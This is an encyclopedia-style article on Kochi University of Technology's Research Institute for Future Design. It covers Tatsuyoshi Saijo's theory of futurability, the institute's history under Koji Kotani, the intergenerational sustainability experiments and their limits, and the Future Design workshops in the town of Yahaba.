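# The Research Institute for Future Design at Kochi University of Technology

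## The institute in Kochi and the idea behind it

The Research Institute for Future Design is part of Kochi University of Technology, a public university on the Japanese island of Shikoku. Its economists study decisions that can burden people not yet born, such as those about public debt, forests and the climate. They use a method called Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, the institute's founding director, began to develop in 2012 with colleagues at Osaka University. Koji Kotani, also an economist, now directs the institute.

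In a Future Design session, a group of residents, officials or students discusses a question about their town, company or country. At least some of them become an "imaginary future generation", thinking and speaking as people who live at a stated date, often decades ahead, but are the same age as they are now. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) describes the usual steps. These participants describe the society they imagine living in, then write a "future history" of how that society came about between today and their own date. From this history they identify the choices that people in the present face. In Yahaba, the northern town that first used the method on a large scale, they put on festival coats to mark the change of role.

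### A dinner in Amherst

Saijo had spent years studying social dilemmas, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each person gains more by holding back. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, for which he had designed a set of rules, the "approval mechanism", that got experimental subjects to cooperate. In *Beginning of Future Design*, a 2019 magazine article, Saijo traces the idea behind the institute to March 2012, when he presented this work at the University of Massachusetts at the invitation of a former student, John Stranlund. Afterwards, he recalls, the party discussed a gap in the work at a Chinese restaurant in Amherst. The players in a prisoner's dilemma are all alive and can bargain, but many of the people who will bear the burden of climate change and public debt do not exist yet. Saijo suggested picking some living people to represent them and negotiate with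 the rest, a group he called the "Ministry of the Future".

Stranlund's wife, Laura, replied that the Iroquois had already done this, deciding issues about the future from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come. Saijo writes that he was shocked and spent the night in his hotel room reading about them. He tells the story again, with small differences, in the Future Design Research Center's *Future Design Declaration*. In both versions he has the idea before he hears of the Iroquois, so their example gave him a precedent and a good deal of encouragement rather than the method itself.

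It is less clear how good a precedent the Iroquois are. The Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, are a confederacy of five and later six nations from the Great Lakes region, and Saijo writes that their constitution prescribed a mechanism for becoming people of the future. That constitution, the Great Binding Law, does require leaders to keep coming generations in view, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", but it contains no rule about a seventh generation. In the 1916 English text, reproduced in Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution*, the number seven appears in a passage on temperament, where a leader's skin should be seven spans thick to withstand anger and criticism. Wood, in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an opinion piece for an American association of academics, noticed the same thing and suspected a modern myth, though he left open whether an older tradition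 existed.

The law was oral for centuries before anyone wrote it down, so a gap in one written version doesn't settle whether it included the principle. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, attributes the principle to the Peacemaker, the confederacy's founder, in PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865*. In Lyons's version, those who sit in council should decide on behalf of the seven generations to come. This duty to consider descendants does not involve speaking as them, and the role-play at the centre of Future Design looks like Saijo's own addition. Saijo also repeats the claim that the Iroquois shaped the American political system. Historians still disagree about this, according to *Iroquois and the Founding Fathers*, and Gordon Wood, a historian of the American founding, rejects the claim outright in a comment carried by the History News Network.

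Back in Osaka, Saijo told the story to a monthly meeting of young engineering researchers at the university's Center for Environmental Innovation Design for Sustainability. They renamed themselves the Seventh-Generation Study Group, then the Ministry of the Future Project. They settled on Future Design because by then they wanted to design systems that could withstand change, rather than a single ministry. One member, Michinori Uwasu, introduced the argument that markets fail because future people cannot take part in them. The group had almost no money for research, so Keishiro Hara, Uwasu and Masashi Kuroda tested the idea of imaginary future generations on students in their classes. Saijo moved to Kochi in 2013 but kept attending the Osaka meetings. In spring 2015 the group published a book that he describes as a declaration of the research they would do if they had funds.

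### Future failure and futurability

Saijo calls the harm that one generation's choices impose on later ones "future failure". His examples include greenhouse gases, disrupted nitrogen cycles and government borrowing. In *Future Design* (2018), a working paper that sets out the theory at length, he put Japan's public debt at 2.36 times its annual output. He cited a calculation that raising the consumption tax from 8 to about 38 per cent for a hundred years would cover only around 60 per cent of the debt, and asked whether any generation would accept such an increase without complaint.

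Saijo's explanation of why people keep doing this starts from human nature. He takes three traits from the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky. "Contrast" is the tendency to react to changes and to one's position relative to others rather than to absolute levels. For example, someone running from a lion with a group only needs to avoid being last. "Sociality" is the capacity to cooperate, which people have to learn. "Impulse" is the pull of whatever is in front of them. Saijo adds a fourth trait, optimism, because most people expect their future to be better than it turns out to be.

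Saijo argues that markets, democracy and science do little to protect future generations. A person who will live in 2100 has no money to bid today for the forest or oil she would like left alone, and investors who do look ahead discount her benefits to present values. She also cannot vote, and a mayoral candidate who promised to ban fossil-fuel vehicles and chemical fertiliser immediately for her sake would probably lose. Researchers, meanwhile, mostly pursue what interests them. Saijo's example is the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia, which provided cheap fertiliser and prevented famine but also supplied explosives and disrupted the nitrogen cycle.

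Saijo then suggests that cheap fossil fuel strengthened contrast, impulse and optimism from the Industrial Revolution onwards and weakened sociality, and that the people it changed went on to reshape markets and democracy around growth. This is the most speculative step in his argument, and he notes that hardly any research connects these traits with social systems. The argument about exclusion doesn't depend on it, because future people are absent from today's markets and elections whatever the history of human character. Living people may still take them into account, however, since parents save and vote with their children in mind. Saijo grants that some investment may be of this kind but sees little evidence that it is normal practice.

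Saijo's remedy begins with parents, who eat less when food is short so that their children can eat, and who do not feel this only as a loss. He asks whether people can extend the same disposition to those who are not their relatives. He calls this "futurability" and defines it as the capacity "to feel happiness by aiming for the happiness of future generations", even when that means giving something up now. He objects to the usual formula for sustainable development, which is to meet present needs without compromising those of the future, because he thinks some present needs will have to go unmet. Reducing the next generation's debt, for example, requires people today to give something up. He also distinguishes futurability from longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. His own claim is that people are able to care about future generations and can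 enjoy doing so.

Saijo thinks people rarely use this capacity because modern institutions give them few occasions to, so he wants new institutions, not just better arguments. This is a break from his earlier work in mechanism design, a branch of economics in which the designer takes people's preferences as fixed and writes rules under which self-interested players reach a good result. Nudges also leave preferences unchanged, and they alter behaviour only slightly. Saijo writes that they might cut greenhouse gas emissions by a few per cent but are unlikely to bring them close to zero. Future Design is meant to change how people think. Its main device is the imaginary future generation. In the first laboratory test, the share of groups choosing a sustainable option rose from 28 to 60 per cent when one of the three members took that role. A second device requires the present generation to leave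 its successors a record of its reasons.

Saijo defines futurability as a feeling, which makes it difficult to study because experimenters mostly observe choices. A player who argues for the sustainable option may have discovered a new source of happiness, or may simply be doing the job the experimenter assigned. Only the first would be futurability in Saijo's sense, though either would be useful to a town council.

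### Presentability, pastability and Past Design

In November 2025 Saijo added two more capacities to the theory. One, "presentability", is like futurability but concerns people alive today. It is the capacity to gain happiness from aiming at the happiness of one's contemporaries, again at some personal sacrifice. Its absence leads to what he calls present failures, such as extreme inequality, which a perfectly efficient market can produce. Present and future failures overlap, since the top tenth of emitters account for 48 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

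Saijo admits that nobody has a reliable way to activate presentability directly. He calls ordinary planning, in which people look ahead from the present, "Present Design", and finds that it ties participants to their current interests. He hopes there is an indirect way to activate presentability. In one study, people of higher social status gave themselves more when dividing income, but divided it almost equally when they judged the same question as imaginary future people. They may have felt compassion for their contemporaries, or they may have judged as detached observers. Saijo says the relationship needs more research.

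Saijo defines "pastability" differently from the other two, as the ability to evaluate what people in the past decided and did. He first tries a mirror-image definition, but it fails because the sacrifice would belong to people long dead and the beneficiary would be oneself. Judging the past is meant to give participants practice at becoming imaginary future people, which they often find hard.

Past Design, an exercise developed by Yoshinori Nakagawa, provides this practice. Nakagawa led much of the early experimental work in Kochi and is now at Sophia University in Tokyo. Participants send thanks, criticism or advice to the people who made earlier decisions, and may then imagine what would have happened if those people had chosen differently. A participant who tells the people of 1995 what they should have done is in the same position as someone in 2055 telling us what we should have done.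 In a forestry exercise at the Kochi institute, for instance, participants read newspaper articles from thirty years earlier and discussed what they would have asked of society then, before choosing a policy as people living thirty years from now.

Facilitators most often run the sequence as present, past, future, so that people notice how much their own views have changed. Nakagawa has found that starting with the past leads people to take more account of the future, even when they discuss the present. When time is short, organisers tend to drop the present-day stage, and some go straight to the future. Other parts of the extended theory rest on impressions. Saijo rates older people as more original than the young when they take a future role, but more stuck when they speak as themselves. He describes these ratings as his own subjective evaluation from many workshops.

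### From a research centre to an institute

Saijo reports that he started the first experimental work in Kochi in 2014 with money from Kochi University of Technology, which gave each of its researchers more than one million yen. When he was short of student helpers, the social psychologists Nobuhiro Mifune and Asuka Komiya and the economist Yoshio Kamijo helped him.

A Future Design Research Center preceded the institute. Its opening event was a free public symposium in Kochi City on 23 January 2016, which the university announced in a press release, *環境経済・政策学会設立20周年記念シンポジウム* (2016). The symposium also marked the twentieth anniversary of Japan's Society for Environmental Economics and Policy Studies, and the prefectural government co-organised it. Saijo, whom the release lists as a visiting professor, spoke on Future Design. Kamijo spoke on combining it with Demeny voting, a proposal to give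 parents extra votes on behalf of their children.

The institute opened on 1 July 2017, according to Kochi University of Technology's *History*, and its rooms opened that autumn. The university's *Research Institute for Future Design launched at ceremony* (2017) records that about thirty people, including Saijo and the university's president, Masahiko Isobe, attended a ceremony on 8 September. The rooms covered about 150 square metres on the fourth floor of a building in Kochi City, with a view of the castle.

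Two years later, Kochi University of Technology's *フューチャー・デザイン研究所が土佐経済同友会と共同研究協定を締結* (2019) announced a joint research agreement between the institute and a local business group, the Tosa Association of Corporate Executives. The agreement was to be signed on 9 November 2019, followed by a group session on measures of happiness in Kochi. The release describes the institute's main mission as putting Future Design into practice in society and doing research of academic value, with each supporting the other. Members of the business association later led the creation of a separate body, the General Incorporated Association Future Design, which introduces the method to companies, local governments and schools.

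By 2025 Saijo had moved to Kyoto University of Advanced Science, where he works at its Future Design Research Center. His November 2025 paper lists no post in Kochi. The succession appears friendly. *Becoming a society where people aren't afraid to stand out*, Kochi University of Technology's February 2026 profile of Kotani, describes the institute as the legacy of Saijo, now professor emeritus.

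Kotani is an environmental and experimental economist with a doctorate from Cornell University, and he helped lead the Kochi experiments from the early years. The 2026 profile gives neither a headcount nor a budget for the institute. *Future design and experimental economics for intergenerational sustainability*, Kotani's undated call for doctoral students, names one other member, the lecturer Moinul Islam. The institute looks like a small group close to Kotani's own laboratory, with fieldwork in Bangladesh, Nepal and Nigeria as well as Kochi.

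The institute is also no longer the movement's only centre. Kyushu University hosts a consortium for teaching the method, the Finance Ministry has its own Future Design group, and the Future Design Research Center in Kyoto runs workshops about twice a month. The Kochi institute is not on the Kyoto centre's list of sponsors for the annual Future Design conference. Kochi's strength is in experiments, and Kotani reports progress there. He writes that academic recognition was limited at first, but that leading economics journals now publish papers with "Future Design" in the title.

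### Kotani's change of emphasis

Kotani describes the institute's purpose quite differently from Saijo. Kotani (2025), *経済・経営へのフューチャー・デザイン応用可能性*, is a set of seminar slides from 22 May on applying the method to economics and management. In it, Kotani says the institute wants to spread self-fulfilment, sustainability and future possibilities through society. Gratitude from the next generation is still part of the institute's vision, but much of the talk is about how a person or organisation arrives at a vision, a list of missions (problems that stand in the way) and a strategy (the habits and rules that keep the work going). Kotani says a good vision has to be unusual enough to startle people and simple enough to picture.

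Kotani bases this on the economist Katsuhito Iwai's argument that profit under capitalism comes from difference. In this account, merchants of the fifteenth to eighteenth centuries profited by carrying goods between places, and industrial firms by owning better factories, while today profit comes from meaning and from having a story of one's own. Kotani extends the argument from companies to states, towns and schools, which he expects to lose people and go bankrupt if they do not stand out. In school workshops in Kochi, he names Elon Musk and the baseball player Shohei Ohtani and asks pupils at what level they want to start standing out. He warns them that those who do only what AI or other people can do will have to compete on price. One project in the slides would let pupils consult an AI agent that plays their ideal future self.

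Kotani (2026), writing as director, explains the shift in *Future Designと経済、そして、成長* ("Future Design, the Economy, and Growth"), the opening essay in the March issue of the Finance Ministry's magazine. He writes that early research tried to get people to treat the concerns of future generations as their own. Through teaching in schools and universities and training teachers and company staff, he then found that many people did not yet treat even their own future as their own and had no vision for it. He suspects that Japanese society offers too few chances to learn how to form one.

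This diagnosis differs from Saijo's. In Saijo's theory, people see their present interests too clearly and the method makes them less attached to those interests, whereas Kotani's pupils have no clear aims to let go of. The two remedies may even conflict. Saijo blamed a society "blindly focused on growth" and listed attention to one's rank among others as a trait that works against the future. Kotani hopes that people with distinctive visions will help Japan grow strongly, and standing out is a matter of rank. Kotani answers that personal and common aims can be reconciled. His model is Japan's national football team, whose players pursue their own careers in Europe and still play for Japan.

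Parts of the earlier approach remain. The call for doctoral students still describes taking the perspective of future generations as an effective route to sustainability, and the forestry exercise closely follows the older pattern. Kotani has also taken up a weakness of the earlier research, most of which measured what people said or chose on the spot. To find out whether changes last, his team has followed 300 rural households in Bangladesh for three months to see whether Future Design altered what they ate. The school programme has no comparable result yet. Kochi University of Technology reports that he intends to track pupils over the long term to see how those with a vision of their own behave later. A further question, and the one Saijo started with, is whether such pupils will also give something up for people they will never meet.

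## Laboratory and field experiments on sacrifice for later generations

The Kochi group's main experimental tool is the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game. Players take turns in a fixed order, alone or in groups of three, with each turn representing a generation. Each generation chooses between an unsustainable option that pays X and a sustainable option that pays X − D. An unsustainable choice lowers both payments by D for every later generation, while a sustainable choice leaves them unchanged for the next generation. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones, who have already made their choice and left.

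As an illustration, take X = 3,600 and D = 900, with four generations that all choose the same way:

| Generation | All choose unsustainably | All choose sustainably |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 10,800 |

Each generation earns 900 more by choosing unsustainably, whatever the others do, but the four generations together earn 1,800 more if they all choose sustainably than if they all choose unsustainably. A sustainable choice costs the generation that makes it 900 and saves 900 for each later generation, so it raises the total only if at least two more generations follow. The experimenters did not tell players how many generations there would be, because a group that knew it was the last would have no reason to choose sustainably.

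Saijo reports Saito's calculation of how patient someone would have to be to prefer the sustainable path. If the line of generations never ends, one unsustainable choice gives the current generation an extra 900 and costs every later generation 900. At a discount rate of r per generation, those losses total 900/r today, so the sustainable choice is worthwhile when r is below 1. With thirty-year generations, that is a discount rate below about 2.3 per cent a year.

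### A representative for later groups

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the first version of the game, played in 2014 by 210 students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three played for the sums in the illustration, in yen, so a sustainable choice cost each member about 300 yen. They had ten minutes to agree on an option and earned nothing from the game if they ran over. In some groups, one member drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would play later. This member's pay still depended on the present group's choice, so they lost money if they persuaded the group to choose the sustainable option.

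Thirty of the students only received what earlier groups had left them, so the analysis covers 180 students in 60 groups. Seven of the 25 groups without a representative (28 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60 per cent). The difference was significant in a chi-square test (p = 0.019) and remained so (p = 0.022) after the researchers adjusted for a group's place in line and the money available to it.

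The other two members changed their views too, with 54 per cent favouring the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. Groups with a representative also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average compared with three and a half.

The effect of having a representative depended on whether everyone in the group was "prosocial". Students counted as prosocial if they mostly chose equal divisions in a standard test, taken after the game, in which people repeatedly divide money between themselves and a stranger. In groups made up entirely of prosocial students, a representative made no significant difference. In the other groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose sustainably, compared with none of the 9 without one.

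These tests treat the 60 groups as separate observations, although each group could read its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard. The groups formed twelve chains of five, and only the chains were independent. The pattern still appears when chains are compared, with two to five sustainable choices in each chain that had a representative and zero to three in each chain that did not. But twelve chains is a small sample for a result that so much later work relies on.

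### Bangladesh and Nepal

Having one group member act as "minister of future" did not make groups in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, more likely to choose sustainably. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) report in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* that 31 per cent of groups chose sustainably in the basic game and 29 per cent did so with a minister. The players were adults from many occupations, including some who lived in slums.

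The same researchers also ran the game in Bogra, a rural area. According to Saijo, 74 per cent of groups there chose sustainably without a representative and 86 per cent with one, which he counts as an increase. However, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes the representative as ineffective among the general public in Bangladesh, so the rural rise is at best weak evidence of an effect.

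The gap between city and countryside was much larger than any effect the representative had. The researchers link it to social preferences, since 45 per cent of the players in Bogra were prosocial and only about 20 per cent in Dhaka. The figure was 78 per cent among the Kochi students, though they took the test without money at stake, while the Bangladeshi players were paid for their answers.

In Nepal, the Kochi group tested whether discussion alone helps later generations. Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues compared people's opinions before and after they talked in groups of three (*Can deliberative democracy resolve intergenerational sustainability dilemma?*, 2022). City residents supported the unsustainable option more often than villagers did. They also changed their minds more often, because they disagreed more at the start, but the changes did not favour later generations. According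 to Saijo, discussion had "hardly any impact".

Giving parents extra votes may even backfire. In an experiment by Hizen that Saijo describes, some participants had one vote, some had a second vote on behalf of a child, and those representing the future generation had none. Under ordinary voting, many people with one vote supported an even split with the future generation. When others received a second vote, many of those with one vote switched to the option that paid the present generation more.

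### Future ahead and back

After the representative failed in Dhaka, Shahrier and colleagues designed a procedure called "future ahead and back", in which every member of the group takes the future role. The three members first imagine that they are the next generation and discuss, for up to five minutes, which option they would ask the present group to choose. They then discuss the choice again from their own position. If their decision matches their earlier request, it is final; otherwise, they decide by anonymous majority vote.

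With this procedure, 39 of 48 groups in Dhaka (81 per cent) chose sustainably. The researchers compared whole chains this time and found the difference from the basic game significant at the 1 per cent level. Groups with no prosocial members chose sustainably 80 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the basic game.

This is the largest effect in the Kochi group's work with the game, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the basic game or the new procedure. They ran the first in early 2015 and the second in mid-2016. The new procedure also added a second discussion and sometimes a secret vote, either of which could have contributed to the effect.

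Shahen and colleagues removed the discussion and the vote and assigned people at random. Their 97 students in Kochi each played alone, in 36 situations that differed in what earlier players had done and in the ratio of X to D, which indicates how many more unsustainable choices players can make before the money runs out. Only one situation was real and determined a student's pay from the game, but the students could not tell which.

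In the treatment group, a student in fifth place, for example, first imagined being sixth and stated which option the sixth player would want the fifth to choose. The student then made the actual decision as the fifth player. Students in this group chose the sustainable option 44.5 per cent of the time, against 33.7 per cent for those who simply decided. Using a regression, the researchers estimated the effect at 15.8 percentage points, which is higher than the raw difference because the regression adjusts for the treatment group happening to contain fewer prosocial students. However, the students took the test of social preferences after the game, so the procedure could have influenced their answers.

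The main test, a chi-square on all 3,492 choices, gives p < 0.01, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because the choices came from only 97 students. When the researchers gave each student a single score, the difference had a p-value of 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The procedure mattered most when the money was close to running out. In that situation, the model predicts a sustainable choice 27 per cent of the time without the procedure and 47 per cent with it, compared with 41 and 44 per cent when the money was far from running out. Students who decided without the procedure seem to have given up on sustainability when it was nearly lost, while those who had first spoken for the next player did not. Shahen and colleagues suggest that the procedure produces empathy, or discomfort at asking for one thing and doing another, but they did not test either explanation.

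### Forests, public debt and a carbon tax

Policy choices rarely include an option that is sustainable by definition. In a forest-management experiment published in 2019, Nakagawa, Kotani and two colleagues gave 155 residents of Kochi Prefecture five options for the future of the prefecture's forests, which cover 84 per cent of its land. Saijo reports that people who spoke only as themselves most often wanted to turn the forests over to recreation before discussing the question in groups of four, and most often chose minimal care for unprofitable forests afterwards.

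Other participants first did a Past Design exercise with old newspapers, then took the role of people living thirty years in the future. Their most common choice was to build forest roads so that forestry could continue, but this was already the most common choice after the Past Design exercise. The result therefore supports Past Design but gives little evidence that taking the future role changed their choices. Whether forest roads serve later generations better than the alternatives is also a matter of judgement.

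A related experiment on public finance had a mixed result. Arai and Nakagawa recruited 379 residents of the prefecture and gave some of them the same two exercises. According to Saijo, the exercises increased support for a policy aimed at regional self-reliance among people who scored above the median on critical thinking or on concern for the next generation. Hiromitsu found a broader effect when teams of three in different parts of Japan chose between postponing a public burden for at least thirty years and sharing it with future generations. Of the 83 ordinary teams, 72 per cent chose to share the burden, compared with 88 per cent of the 65 teams that had an imaginary future member. Support for sharing also rose after discussion, which Hiromitsu thought might reflect pressure to conform.

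The largest of these policy tests comes from outside the Kochi group. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed online responses from 950 people in Taiwan in late 2021. They told a randomly chosen half to imagine travelling to 2050 in a time machine, describe life there in writing, and return as representatives of future generations. Everyone then compared five schemes in pairs. Four included a carbon tax and would halve emissions by 2050 compared with 2005. The fifth had no tax, and emissions would rise by 41 per cent. The exercise made people 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer each tax to no tax.

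Some of these taxes required little sacrifice. Two included rebates of NT$80,000 or NT$100,000 per person, against an increase of NT$11,000 in yearly electricity bills, and three came with forecasts of higher national output. People could choose them out of self-interest. The exception was a tax with no rebate and lower forecast output, whose revenue would all go to the treasury. Most people who had not done the exercise preferred no tax to this one, and the exercise raised support for it by about 13 points, as much as for the others. That is the best sign in the survey that people would accept a cost, although respondents were only stating a preference and all received the same NT$50 voucher.

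In an earlier study, Shaw and others asked people to imagine the future, but this did not increase their willingness to donate to environmental organisations, whether those worked on air pollution or climate change. Kuo and colleagues, who include Shaw, suggest that the participants only pictured future conditions and were not told to represent the people living then. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that representing future people matters more than imagining the future, but it was proposed after the fact.

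### Whose later generations

A player may care about some successors more than others. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, without using an imaginary future generation. They divided 1,393 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then had each person play one turn of the game alone. Players chose sustainably 58 per cent of the time when the next player would come from their own group, 49 per cent when they knew nothing about the successor, and 41 per cent when the successor belonged to the other group.

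The gap was wider in a second study, which varied the successors' nationality. In this study, 1,781 people in Japan imagined playing the game, without payment. Of those with Japanese successors, 54 per cent chose sustainably, compared with 42 per cent of those who weren't told their successors' nationality and 27 per cent of those with Chinese successors. In both studies, people felt more responsible for successors from their own group, and this feeling accounted for at least part of the difference.

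Imada and colleagues infer that campaigns about distant places threatened by climate change, such as Tuvalu, could backfire, and that presenting the problem as local may work better. Future Design exercises usually do this already, because residents imagine the future of their own town or prefecture. This local focus also limits what we can conclude from a successful exercise about problems like climate change, where many of the people who benefit will live in other countries.

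### Playing along, small stakes and fading effects

Kamijo and colleagues warned that participants may do what they think the experimenter wants. Professors gave the instructions to Japanese students, who may have felt pressure to play their part, so the study could overestimate the effect. They called for replications in countries with weaker norms and less hierarchy, such as Australia. Their instructions did use neutral wording, with "subgroup" in place of "generation" and no mention of the study's purpose.

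The shift among the other two members is more informative than the representative's arguments for later groups, because the representative was only following instructions. Nobody had told the other two to care about later groups, although they knew that someone in the room had that job and could guess why. The result in Dhaka also counts against the explanation that participants only wanted to please the experimenters. The experimenters there used the title "minister of future", a clear hint of the study's purpose, but the groups behaved as if the minister were absent.

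The objection applies more strongly to future ahead and back, because participants state what their successors would want and the experimenter then sees whether they ignore it. Someone who wants to look consistent will make the same choice as someone who feels concern for those successors. The carbon-tax survey has a similar problem, because the instructions reminded the treatment group, just before they chose, that present emissions affect the future climate. In that group, people who expected others to condemn them for doing nothing were more likely to favour a tax, but this link was not significant in the control group. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sense of pressure from future generations, though the pressure could equally have come from the survey.

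The stakes are also small. Kamijo and colleagues set the cost at 300 yen per person, partly to keep total pay in line with other experiments at the university. In Dhaka, when the group split its money equally, a sustainable choice cost each player 60 taka, about a ninth of an average Bangladeshi household's daily income. That is a noticeable sum, but far smaller than a lasting tax increase. Shahen and colleagues cite a review of similar giving experiments in which people became less generous as the amounts grew. But their own procedure worked best when the sacrifice was a large share of the player's payment, so the effect may not disappear as restraint becomes more costly.

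The "later generations" in these games are other participants, and in the first Kochi experiment players could see them in the waiting room. Kamijo and colleagues did this so that players would believe the next groups existed, but they accept that it may have made the future feel closer than it is, and they suggest delaying the payments in later studies. The game does reproduce one real reason for hesitating, which is that the next group might not continue what the current one started. Kuo and colleagues cite an analysis of players' discussions by Timilsina and others, which found that groups held back because of this "risk of unsucceeded goodwill".

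Researchers know least about how long the effects last. Most of these experiments record a choice made within minutes of the role-play. Shahen and colleagues mention a game in which each player could pass money on to the next, and self-sacrifice disappeared as people repeated the decision. Kuo and colleagues cite one study that found lasting changes in people's diets after they took past, present and future viewpoints. Kotani's team also tracked food habits, for three months in rural Bangladesh, but households may change their diet as much for their own health as for later generations.

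## Workshops in Yahaba and other Japanese towns

Yahaba is a town of about 28,000 people in Iwate Prefecture, in northern Japan, just south of Morioka. It has used Future Design for decisions ranging from its water supply to its main town plan, and began this work with Osaka University rather than Kochi. The dates here come from Yoshioka's *将来世代と共創する矢巾町の未来戦略*, an undated set of slides by the official who ran the town's water workshops. Residents had been meeting to discuss water since January 2009. A national television programme featured the town in October 2014, and Yoshioka learned of Future Design when Keishiro Hara telephoned him from Osaka. Yahaba signed a research agreement with Osaka University in July 2015 and one with Kochi University of Technology in November 2016. The first Future Design sessions took place between the two agreements, before the Kochi institute existed.

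### Water before Future Design

Yahaba's water pipes were wearing out, and its falling population would leave fewer people to pay for new ones. But when town staff interviewed 954 people in shopping centres and other public places, the main complaints were about the price and taste of the water. The town therefore recruited paid volunteers, called "water supporters", to study the water supply at monthly workshops. Seven people applied in the first year. They and their successors compared tap water with mineral water, visited the purification plant and went through figures on the state of the pipes. In March 2012, participants proposed adding ¥200 to water charges as a reserve for replacing pipes, although this would have paid for only a few hundred metres.

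JFS's *Yahaba Waterworks Supporters Workshop* (2015), a newsletter article by the water journalist Junji Hashimoto, describes one of these meetings shortly before Future Design was introduced there. The facilitators asked some 20 residents whether the town's priorities for water would change in 30 or 50 years. Participants replied that their generation had to pay its share and should not pass the burden on. Some compared a higher bill to saving up for a new refrigerator. These residents were already willing to pay more for the sake of later residents without being asked to imagine being someone else.

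### The town in 2060

Hara's project report to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, *仮想将来世代との共創によるビジョン設計・合意形成手法の検討* (2016), describes four sessions held between September 2015 and February 2016 about Yahaba in the year 2060. Between 20 and 25 residents, aged from their twenties to their eighties, attended each session. The organisers divided them into two present-day groups and two imaginary future groups, and kept mostly the same people in the future groups throughout.

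In the first two sessions, each group worked in its own room, without knowing what the others were discussing, and drew up a vision for 2060 with measures to achieve it. In the third, each group ranked its measures. In the fourth, each present-day group met one of the imaginary future groups, and the pair negotiated a joint list for the town's regional revitalisation strategy.

The present-day groups started from visible problems, such as waiting lists for nurseries and weakening ties between neighbours. The imaginary future groups started from what the town already had, including its people, culture and environment, and asked how to build on it. They also gave more priority to complicated problems that would take a long time to solve. Ichioka (2026) gives an example in *「将来世代に配慮したまちづくり」を行うためのフューチャー・デザインの活用*, a case study published by Japan's interior ministry. Both sides wanted to attract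 companies, but the present-day groups wanted jobs for current residents, while the future groups wanted companies that would help farmers process and sell their own produce, or help make Yahaba known as a healthy place to live.

Some of this difference came from the instructions. The organisers told the future groups to speak for the people of 2060 and to think about society as a whole rather than themselves, so it is not surprising that they made more proposals for the general good. Hara also warns that the facilitator's style or the first speaker's comments may have swayed a group's decisions. With only two groups in each role, one persuasive person could account for much of the contrast.

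The negotiations were difficult. The groups used various tactics, including trying to win over the other side, and the organisers could not always tell which point in time each group had in mind. Hara thinks some present-day participants came to understand the future groups' ideas. Such understanding is useful in a planning exercise, but an agreed list does not show whether anyone accepted a sacrifice they would otherwise have refused.

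In March 2016 Nakagawa, then still in Kochi, interviewed two women from the imaginary future groups about their experience of the role. He interpreted their answers to mean that they looked for solutions as if today's constraints had gone. He also thought they expected problems people already recognise to be solved fairly soon, so they set these aside and considered what would make a good future. The second habit could be harmful, because public debt and climate change are widely recognised problems, and a group that assumes they will be solved could leave people in 2060 to deal with them.

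### The rise in water rates

Yahaba then ran its own Future Design workshops with the water supporters. Participants again proposed higher rates, and according to Ichioka all the other supporters agreed. The town included a rate increase in the water management strategy it drew up in fiscal 2015. In 2018 the administration, the council and residents agreed to the increase without serious dispute.

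People often cite this as Future Design's main practical success, but residents had proposed a rise more than three years before the first Future Design session, after learning about the pipes and the accounts. Ichioka argues that the earlier proposal started from problems people could already see and lacked the viewpoint of future generations. That seems too strong, since in the conversation Hashimoto heard, those residents were explicitly trying to spare later residents.

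Future Design more plausibly changed what the discussion covered. Yoshioka links the 2015 strategy to a 70-year cycle for replacing pipes and to an escape from narrow, departmental thinking. Participants considered road maintenance and repairs to the pavement above the pipes as well as the pipes. A 70-year replacement cycle is a much larger commitment than a ¥200 reserve. But the same residents had also studied for three more years, and no comparable group continued without the role-play, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to Future Design.

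### The same people in both roles

Bargaining between separate groups takes many meetings, so researchers next had every participant take both roles. *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2021) describes three sessions held in Yahaba between January and March 2017. Researchers in Osaka again led the team, which also included Saijo and Yoichi Hizen of Kochi University of Technology and Yoshioka from the town hall.

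The researchers drew 1,000 names at random from the residents' register, offered payment, and took the first 26 people who accepted. Two groups discussed public housing in 2050 and two discussed other public facilities. In the first session, participants spoke as themselves. In the second, they took the role of residents of 2050 and discussed the same subject. In the third, they could take either viewpoint or both, but had to give reasons for their proposals and write advice to the next generation.

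After each session, participants filled in a worksheet and rated 33 statements from 1 to 5. When they imagined themselves living in 2050, their average rating for welfare as a serious problem fell from 4.62 to 4.39, while the rating for population rose from 4.00 to 4.48 and for public finances from 4.23 to 4.43. Hara and colleagues suggest that debt and population decline pass from one generation to the next, whereas a generation can deal with its own welfare problems. Participants also became more confident that Yahaba would be a comfortable place to live in 2050, with the average rating rising from 3.72 to 4.22 over the three sessions.

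Agreement that "the people of today" were responsible for the issues rose from 3.25 after the second session to 4.00 after the third. The rise may reflect a growing sense of duty, or it may reflect a different understanding of "today", since participants had spent the second session speaking as people of 2050.

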